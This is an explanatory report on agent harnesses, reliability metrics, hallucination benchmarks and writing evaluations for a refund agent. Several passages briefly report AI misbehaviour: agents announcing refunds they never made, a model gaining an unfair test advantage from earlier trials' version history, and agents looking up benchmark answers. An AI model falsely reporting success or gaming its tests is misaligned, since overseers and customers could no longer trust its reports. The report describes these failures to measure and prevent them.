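# How evaluation methods and context management affect the reliability of language model products

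## What is a language model product made of, and where can it fail?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Products built on language models, such as chat assistants, coding tools and automated customer service, add a good deal of ordinary software. This software, which engineers call the harness or agent harness, chooses the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests and determines when the work is finished. An agent is a model running inside a harness. It calls tools, reads the results and acts again until it stops. OpenAI engineer Gabriel Chua includes a third part in his description of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. He describes Codex as a model, a harness and "surfaces", the ways people interact with the agent (cited in Willison, 2026).

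The model does less of a product's work than it appears to from outside. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls. It answers one prompt and stops, and it can request a tool but can't run one. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. So if a customer asks for a refund and doesn't get it, the model may be weak, or it may be capable but never have received the refund policy.

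### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of simulated customer service tasks, one of which shows the parts of a product at work. A customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the customer cannot have both. The customer will take whichever saves more money but wants to hear both figures. The agent should explain that the exchange would save $41.64, then process the bottle's return, which saves $54.04.

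The harness starts by building the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. Here, the context contains the shop's instructions and policy, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. Software converts this text into tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both input and output (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The first possible failure is an omission. If the harness leaves out the page on returns, the model does not receive the rule allowing only one change per order, and may promise the customer both. A small shop can include its whole policy every time, but a bank has too many documents for that. In *𝜏-knowledge*, a later test from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, a support agent has to search 698 of them. *Harness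 engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of building a product at OpenAI with no hand-written code, says that anything an agent cannot reach in its context effectively does not exist for that agent.

Next the model responds, either with a message to the customer or with a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its inputs. After looking up the order, the model should call the tool for returning delivered items, with the order number, the item number and the customer's card. But if the harness also offers a general refund tool with a very similar description, the model may interpret the request correctly and still call that tool, which pays out the money without recording a return. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists bloated, overlapping sets of tools among the most common failures its engineers see. It adds that an agent can't be expected to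 choose the right tool when a human engineer can't say for certain which one fits the situation.

The harness then runs the tool. In τ-bench, the tools are short programs that read or change a database of orders. Some of the shop's rules are built into the tools. For example, a call that names a card missing from the customer's profile returns an error. Other rules exist only in the written policy, so the tools will process requests that break them. Tools can also fail on their own. If the payment service issues a $54.04 refund but its reply is lost, a harness that repeats every unanswered call will refund the customer twice, even though the model made only one request and it was correct.

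The harness then adds the result to the history and sends the full history to the model again, so the input grows with every step. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn of a conversation, enough to fill the context window. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length, a step known as compaction. In a long conversation about our water bottle, the shorter version might record that the customer wants a return and an exchange but omit the remark about choosing whichever saves more. The model could then make the exchange, which would be reasonable given the information it has left. Anthropic warns that a summary can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later.

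Finally, a rule ends the run. In Codex, the loop stops when the model produces a plain message instead of another tool call. A message such as "Your refund is on its way" therefore ends the run even if no refund exists. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) treats such false reports of success as the central practical problem and argues that telling the model to be honest is the weakest remedy. Ordinary code should check the database before the run ends. If the refund is missing because the model skipped a step, the model would then get a chance to complete it. A stopping rule can also end the run too early, for instance when the agent reaches a cap on tool calls after looking up the order but before making the return.

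### The harness as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, reduce this loop to a compact definition. A harness is a triple of procedures, h = (C, U, T), that runs a model on a task x. Let sₜ stand for the state after t steps: the history, any files and plans, the condition of the outside environment (here, the shop's database) and the remaining budget. As long as T(sₜ) = 0, the harness repeats three operations:

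- cₜ = C(sₜ)
- aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)
- (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

C builds the context cₜ from the current state. The model π assigns a probability to every possible response to that context, and the action aₜ is one random draw from those probabilities, as the sign ~ indicates. U carries out the action, collects the resulting observation oₜ, and updates the state. T determines when to stop. The agent is the model and harness together.

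In the second line, the model's response depends on cₜ and not on sₜ, so whatever C leaves out of the context cannot influence what the model does, even if it is stored in a file or database. The missing returns page is a fault in C, the double payment is a fault in U, and the premature ending is a fault in T. The other two failures involve both C and U. Tool descriptions belong to C, but U routes the calls. Compaction belongs to U because it rewrites the stored state, and the damage reaches the model through the next context that C builds.

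Other definitions give longer lists. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds where the state is stored, when checks run and how the agent recovers from failures, all of which fit inside the three procedures. De Macedo's definition is stricter. It requires a loop, tools that can change an outside environment, selection of context by its content and not just its length, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. A program that passes the entire history back to the model each time would fail the third condition but meet Wang and colleagues' definition, which allows C to be trivial.

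*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also uses the wider definition of "harness" in practice, since it counts Mini-SWE-Agent as one, a program of about 100 lines that keeps its history without trimming it. The wider definition seems better for experiments because a bare loop can then serve as the baseline for more elaborate designs. Many engineers also call a harness a "scaffold". Hugging Face prefers to use "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and context management, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but concedes that the makers of the best-known coding agents use "harness" for everything except the model.

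### Tests, and the other kind of harness

"Harness" can mean two kinds of software. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an agent harness, which wraps a model so that it can act, from an evaluation harness, which wraps a whole agent so that someone can test it. The evaluation harness sets up test tasks, runs the product on them and records scores. Both contain loops, but the evaluation harness goes from task to task, while the agent harness goes from step to step within one task.

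To test the refund agent, the evaluation harness loads a database of orders and starts a second language model, which plays the customer from a script that the agent never receives. Each attempt at the task is called a trial. Because the model's responses are sampled randomly, two trials of the same task can end differently, so one success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed with the next customer. The trace is the full record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls and results. The grader is the code, model or person that determines whether the trial succeeded.

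A grader can check the trace or the state of the world afterwards, and the two may differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The τ-bench grader works mainly on this principle. It multiplies two scores, each either 0 or 1, so failing either one makes the total 0. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one correct version. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may take any route through the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing the return without first asking the customer to confirm it, and still receive full marks. Someone would have to grade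 the trace to notice the violation.

τ-bench is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing models or agents from different makers. A product eval is a test that a team writes for the behaviour its own product needs. Anthropic sketches one for a refund agent. Code checks that the support ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and looks in the trace for calls that verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. A model judge, meaning a language model used as a grader, reads the conversation for empathy and for a clear explanation. The conversation may take at most ten turns.

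A good benchmark score cannot show that an agent respects a $100 limit, because such rules vary from company to company. The product eval does not show how the company's agent compares with a competitor's. Wang and colleagues stress that a benchmark score belongs to a model and a harness together. A company that chooses a model from a benchmark table and puts it into its own harness is therefore using only part of the system that the benchmark measured.

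### Where the two terms came from

Context engineering is the work of choosing, ordering and trimming what goes into a model's context. The term caught on in June 2025, when Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy both recommended it over "prompt engineering". Willison (2025), who collected their remarks, thought the older term had failed because most people took it to be a pretentious name for typing into a chatbot. The work had also changed. An engineer can write a prompt once, but an agent's context changes at every step as tool results and messages pile up, so somebody has to design how the software chooses among them.

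De Macedo traces the word "harness" from armour and horse tack to the test harness of software engineering, then to the evaluation harness, and finally to agents. The phrase "harness engineering" is much newer, dating from February 2026. On 5 February Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, used it for a personal habit of responding to each agent mistake by building something to prevent it from happening again, such as a line in a file of standing instructions or a small program the agent can use to check its own work. Six days later Lopopolo published an article for OpenAI with the phrase in its title. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, observed that the article itself hardly used the word "harness" and wondered whether the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. Since then the phrase's meaning has broadened from fixing individual mistakes to designing the whole layer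 around the model.

### Change the model, the harness or the tests?

When a product fails, its builders can switch to a stronger model, repair the harness, or fix the test if the agent was right. They can often tell which is needed by reading the trace. Suppose the refund agent promised the customer both the return and the exchange. If the trace shows that the model's context didn't include the rule about one change per order, the harness is at fault. A stronger model given the same context would have lacked the rule too.

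The test should be checked early, since everything else depends on it. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most likely broken. For example, a task might ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checks only one location. Customer service tests have had faults too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, partly because some answer keys contradicted the airline's policy. Sierra's later version of the benchmark, *𝜏³-Bench*, includes corrections from users.

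A failure is harder to attribute to either the model or the context when the context included the relevant rule but the model didn't follow it, perhaps because the rule was in the middle of forty pages. A stronger model might have found the rule, but the weaker model might also have found it in a shorter context.

Lopopolo attributes the OpenAI project's slow start to the agent's lack of tools and structure, not to an incapable model. After each failure, the engineers asked what was missing. This is one team's report on its own project, from a company that sells the agent. Böckeler, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out this commercial interest and adds that the report does not explain how the team verified that the software did what it should.

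Anthropic's engineers have written at length about managing context, but they expect stronger models to need less prescriptive engineering. If they are right, some repairs to a harness will be obsolete by the next model release, and a team might do better to wait. They still expect context to remain a scarce resource.

The two options are also partly linked. According to Chua, OpenAI trains its Codex models together with the Codex harness, so a team that swaps in another model may lose a fit between model and harness that it did not know it had. Reports from individual projects cannot show how much the model and the harness each contribute. To measure that, researchers have to run the same model in several harnesses, and several models in the same harness, on the same tasks.

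## How can reliability be measured separately from average success?

The usual score for an agent is its average success rate, the share of trials that succeed across all the tasks in a test. Two agents with the same average can be very different to work with. Suppose agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, while agent B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so both average 90%. A company that deploys B can find out which kind of request fails and send those requests to staff. With A, any request may fail, even one that succeeded before.

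Two measures bring out the difference. Let p be the chance that one trial of a task succeeds, and suppose that trials don't influence each other. Then for k trials:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one trial succeeds
- pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k trials succeed

A benchmark reports pass@k and pass^k averaged over its tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Agent A scores almost 100% on pass@8 but only 0.9⁸, about 43%, on pass^8. Agent B scores 90% on both, because repeating a task never changes the result. The two metrics therefore rank the agents in opposite orders.

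The right measure for a product depends on what happens to the failed trials. A coding tool that writes eight patches and keeps one that passes the project's tests benefits from a high pass@k. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer, and if eight customers make the same request, all eight need the right answer, so pass^k suits it better. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k along with τ-bench, and some newer benchmarks have adopted it. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from the testing company Artificial Analysis lists pass^5 as the score for AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data analysis tasks that each agent attempts five times.

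Testers don't know p, so they must estimate pass^k from a limited number of trials. They can calculate the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four out of five trials, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

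pass^k still mixes two things, how often an agent succeeds and how repeatable its results are. An agent that fails every time has a pass^k of 0, yet its results are perfectly repeatable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore use a different measure, outcome consistency. The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), and it can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this value over all tasks, with the observed success rate standing in for p. It is 1 for agent B and 0.64 for agent A.

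An earlier preprint of the paper calculated this measure incorrectly. The old formula, which was still on Princeton's *Methodology* page in March 2026, used an estimate of variance that is slightly too large for the purpose and divided it by p(1 − p). Whenever the runs disagreed, the ratio exceeded 1 and the score was negative, so the software raised it to 0. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers spotted the error, and the final version corrects it. Outcome consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low.

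### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical fields assess reliability. They found four recurring concerns and defined measures of each for agents, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

Consistency is repeatability under identical conditions, and its score has three equally weighted parts. The first is outcome consistency. The second compares the agent's actions in different runs of the same task, with equal weight on whether it uses the same mix of actions and whether it takes them in the same order. The third measures how consistently the agent uses resources such as money, time and tool calls. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and raise e to the negative of that average. An agent whose resource use typically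 varies by half its mean scores e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, on this part.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers calculate this score for tool failures, changes in the format of data and tools, and rephrased instructions, then average the three.

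Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success. After each task the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, which the researchers convert to a number c between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Three measures use these numbers:

- Calibration is whether confidence matches the success rate. The researchers group results by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.
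- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings give 0.5.
- The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it alone counts towards the predictability score.

An agent can be well calibrated and still be little help. Suppose a code-reviewing agent is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every review. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, so a programmer can't tell from the confidence scores which reviews need a second look. Conversely, if the agent overstates its confidence but ranks its answers correctly, a team can still automate the top half and check the rest.

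Safety here has a narrow meaning, limited harm when something goes wrong. A model judge reads the trace for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer paid, and rates their severity. The score is

- 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

that is, 1 minus the chance of a violation times the average severity of the violations that occur. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts.

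The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and treat it as a separate requirement because an average hides rare, dangerous events. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would lose almost nothing in a combined score. The safety score has a similar weakness. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. A company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds would need to look at the violations themselves.

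### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which people find fairly simple but which require several steps of web browsing, calculation or file reading. They also used the 26 airline tasks in Princeton HAL's cleaned version of τ-bench.

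The protocol called for five runs per task. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. Results still varied because servers round numbers differently depending on how busy they are. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. Other runs changed formats, so "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. A third set injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with probability 0.2.

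Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores behind the final paper, averaged over the two benchmarks. The table compares the oldest model in the study with one of the newest.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Range over 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 16.7% | 71.1% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.90 |
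| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Steady use of resources | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to new formats | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Share without violations | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.99 |
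| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69–0.87 |

Calibration improved most, and violations became much rarer. GPT-5.5 had lower outcome consistency than Claude 3 Haiku, which fails five times out of six. Claude 3 Haiku scored high on consistency mainly because it failed the same tasks every time.

On the 26 airline tasks, the success rate rose from 20.5% in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.761 to 0.795. These figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the protocol, since 60.3% is 47 successes in 78 runs but doesn't match any whole number of successes in 130. With three runs, the consistency scores mean that Claude 3 Haiku had the same result every time on 19 tasks and GPT-5.2 on 20. But at least 16 of Haiku's 19 were consistent failures, whereas GPT-5.2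 succeeded every time on 12 or 13 tasks. Its pass^3 was therefore 46% or 50%, well below its average success rate of 60%.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low in all models, though the tracker's averages are somewhat more favorable for the best ones. The four agents with the highest success rates score between 0.81 and 0.87, while every other agent except Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.73 or less. Part of that lead comes from how the score is calculated, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can't score below 0.36, while an agent at 50% can score 0. Using a small number of runs also raises every agent's score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because some tasks will have the same outcome every time by luck.

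Agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. The researchers also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. This variation doesn't matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

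Discrimination improved less than calibration, and on GAIA some of the newest models got worse. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.567 for discrimination, only slightly better than random ratings. Its Brier score was 0.695, worse than the 0.76 it would have scored by reporting 60.3% confidence on every task. Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models on τ-bench, dropping the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than dropping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A support team that sends low-confidence cases to a person would therefore catch few of the agent's mistakes by asking the agent how sure it is. The researchers used self-ratings because customers of the leading models usually can't inspect the models' internal probabilities.

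Most models scored close to 1 for handling tool faults, but the test was milder than the fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about one injected fault in ten reaches the agent, or 2% of all calls. Rephrased instructions separated the models more clearly. The losses were small on τ-bench for most of the leading models and larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can send an agent off on a different web search. The GAIA results are more trustworthy in the final version than in the preprint, because the researchers closed three routes by which agents could look up the answers.

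On the airline tasks, the judge found violations in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 runs and in 4 of GPT-5.2's. The average severity of these violations was similar, at 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and about 0.63 for GPT-5.2. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the tracker, ten of the 15 models have an average severity of 0.5 (medium) or worse.

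The paper's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability did improve more slowly, but the reliability score makes the difference look larger than it is, because a third of the score is robustness, which was already 0.92 for Claude 3 Haiku and had little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how far each measure is from perfect. Between Claude 3 Haiku and the agent with the best overall reliability, the failure rate fell from 83% to 25%, a factor of 3.3, while the reliability score's distance from 1 fell from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4.

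### Would a good enough model make this unnecessary?

Reliability needs its own measures while models are imperfect, because two models with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in different ways, like agents A and B. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that always succeeds, since it is consistent by definition and perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

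The tracker supports both sides to some extent. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would still make a reasonable choice. Part of this link is built into the measures, since an agent that reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task gets a better Brier score the further that rate is above one half. But agents with nearly equal accuracy can differ in reliability. Two of them succeed 79% and 80% of the time, yet the first scores 0.66 for discrimination and the second 0.54, barely above chance. The first also repeats its order of actions more closely (0.78 against 0.63). A company that wants to send doubtful cases to its staff has good reason to prefer the first, even though the second has a slightly higher average success rate.

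The researchers also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. They recommend choosing and weighting the measures to suit the product, and requiring higher reliability from agents that act without human review.

The study used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and ran each with only one harness. A different harness could change the results considerably, and the researchers plan to test Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also note that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o as the judge, which has reliability problems of its own.

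A more basic difficulty is defining "reliability". In engineering, it is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied to general agents, because nobody can list everything such an agent will be asked to do, and it isn't always clear what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stay closer to the engineering definition and argue that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. If a team changes the prompt, the model or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects. These requirements are realistic for a refund agent, which handles a limited range of requests under a written policy, but much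 harder to meet for a general assistant.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Pan and colleagues would count a system as successful when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and either declines to answer or asks a person for help. An average success rate gives no credit for this. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test that rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question.

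*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's own test, which is meant to correct this. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

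The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is 50%, although it answered only a tenth of the questions incorrectly. Another model answers 50 correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 48, for a rate of 4%. The first model is more useful to someone who can check the answers, while the second is safer for someone who can't.

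Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of such questions, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. On that version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, at 4% each.

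Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the best main score but isn't among the most cautious models. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and scored 67, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly, more than half of those it didn't get right. It leads because it knows enough to make up for the points it loses by guessing. For a support agent, a wrong answer about a refund may do far more harm than a right answer does good, so a company may want to penalise wrong answers more heavily than this test does.

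Two figures that are both called a "hallucination rate" may also measure different things. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) documented from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a few hours later 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model. A buyer has to find out which questions each test used and whether the rate is a share of all answers or only of the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

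## How does a team build and grade tests for its own product?

A public benchmark doesn't measure whether a shop's refund agent follows the shop's own rules, so the shop has to write its own tests. Anthropic's guide to evals describes one procedure. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, describe another in *AI Evals*. In both, teams turn real failures into tasks, grade the results and keep reading traces. The two guides differ on when to write the tests and what to do with a test that the product always passes. In *Building an internal agent*, the engineer Will Larson describes the results of using such tests on an agent in daily use.

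### From traces to tasks

Husain and Shankar suggest starting by reading traces from a varied pool of about 100. One person who knows the customers well reads at least the first 30 without help and notes anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't to blame. For example, if the agent says that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader notes the missing link, even if the agent had no way to look it up. When one mistake causes several others, the reader can record just the first. After 30 traces, a coding agent can search the rest for similar cases, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. If the coding agent starts sooner, its guesses may distract the reader from failures that only someone familiar with the product would notice. The reader can stop when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure.

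They advise against writing a detailed marking scheme first, because people change their minds about what makes a good answer as they read conversations. A shop might plan to pass certain refund requests to its staff, then realize only after reading several conversations how much this frustrates customers.

Complaints help the team find some failures, but customers don't report them all, so every batch should include some traces picked at random. A new product has no traces yet, so the team has to invent requests. A model asked just for test questions tends to produce generic ones. Husain and Shankar get more variety by listing features of a request, such as the type of problem and the customer's mood, writing 20 combinations by hand, and having a model extend the list and turn each combination into a message. The team can find failures with invented requests but can't tell from them how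 common those failures are.

The team then groups the notes by type of failure and counts how many fall into each group. A model can propose the groups, but a person should check them, because the model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login problems even though they need different repairs. Many failures do not need a test. If customers dislike long replies and nobody told the agent to be brief, the team can add that instruction. Husain and Shankar reserve automated tests mainly for failures that persist after such fixes.

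Suppose the refund agent announced a refund it had never made in 12 of 100 traces. A task that tests for this failure needs a starting database, a customer with a request, and a pass condition, such as the database ending up with exactly one refund of $54.04 to the right card. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 such tasks. That is enough early on, when each change to a product tends to have a large effect, but detecting smaller effects takes more tasks. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any attempt at a task, and the team should keep one worked solution that passes, which proves that the task is possible.

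The set also needs requests that the agent should refuse. Otherwise the team may tune the agent until it refunds everyone. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app. Testing only questions that call for a search would have rewarded searching all the time, so Anthropic added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

### Running the tasks and reading the results

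Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the code's version history from earlier trials. Larson's team replaces each tool with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared results, so a test can't access real accounts. The tests run automatically whenever someone proposes a change to the agent's code.

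Larson found the results very informative when every test passed or every test failed, but most runs had a mix of passes and failures. He blames loosely written tests and mock results, and the agent's reliance on written instructions instead of ordinary code, which would behave the same way every time. Even an agent with a 98% chance of success on each of 50 tasks will pass all 50 only 36% of the time, so a rule that blocks every change unless all tests pass would reject most harmless changes.

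Larson is considering a rule, called pass@3, that passes a task if at least one of three tries succeeds. Under that rule, the same agent would pass all 50 tasks more than 99.9% of the time, but a task whose success rate had fallen from 98% to 50% would still pass seven times out of eight. That makes pass@3 the wrong measure for an agent that gets one attempt per customer. Running every task several times and comparing the number of successes with the usual number would be safer, but the team would need to work out how large a drop chance alone can produce. For now, the team uses the results as guidance and doesn't let them block a change.

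After the run, someone has to read the traces again to check the grader. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness and couldn't be reproduced exactly. After fixes, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A team that read only the first score would have badly misjudged the model. Because the harness also changed, the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from better grading.

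### Tests to climb and tests to keep

Anthropic distinguishes between capability evals and regression evals. A capability eval contains tasks that the agent mostly fails, which gives the team something to improve. A regression eval contains tasks that the agent already handles and should pass almost every time. If the regression score falls, a recent change has probably broken something. Once the agent masters a capability task, the team can move it to the regression eval.

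Husain and Shankar are less inclined to keep tests that always pass, and weigh the cost of each test against what it still reveals. A few lines of code that check whether a contact was saved can run on every change forever. A test that uses an expensive model judge and never finds a fault should be run rarely or dropped, unless the failure would be very serious, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information. The two positions are compatible for cheap tests. For expensive ones, Husain and Shankar's advice seems better, provided the team reruns them before major changes, since a new model can bring back an old failure.

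Sources disagree more sharply about when to write tests. Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. Its engineers build some features on a guess about what models will be able to do in a few months, and a test that scores low at first shows them when a new model is good enough. Asked whether teams should work this way, Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no." They say a language model can fail in too many ways to predict, so teams that write tests first spend effort on failures that never happen. They make an exception for definite rules, such as never mentioning a competitor.

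A shop can use both approaches for its refund agent. It can test for its $100 limit before it has any customers, but it can't know in advance that the agent will confuse two similar office chairs. Anthropic has an unusual reason to write tests early, because it also develops the future models it is waiting for.

### Grading the result or the route

Anthropic generally prefers to grade the final result, as τ-bench does, rather than check for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't think of. But even a check of the final result can be too narrow. On one flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 even though it had found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the expected one.

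Larson's tests examine the steps the agent takes. Code checks which tools it did and didn't call, and a model judge assesses qualities such as friendliness. This suits his setup partly because a mock refund tool changes no real database, so there may be no final state to inspect. His checks are also less strict than the ones Anthropic warns about, because they don't require a particular order. Examining the steps is also the only way to tell whether the agent obeyed certain rules, such as verifying the customer's identity before issuing a refund.

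Customers may disagree with a grader that checks only the final state of the database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, the players judged 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both the players and the benchmark can be wrong, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's policy, and this version of τ-bench has known faults in its tasks and grading. Still, a shop that cares about both its policy and its customers can't rely on the database check alone.

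The guides also differ on scoring. Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to make the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Husain and Shankar want every check to be pass or fail, because on a five-point scale people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle to avoid deciding. To record partial progress, they would split the task into separate checks, so that an agent gets, say, four out of five. They also report the share of trials that pass every check. The separate checks keep the detail Anthropic wants and make each judgment easier to repeat.

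### Code, model judges and people

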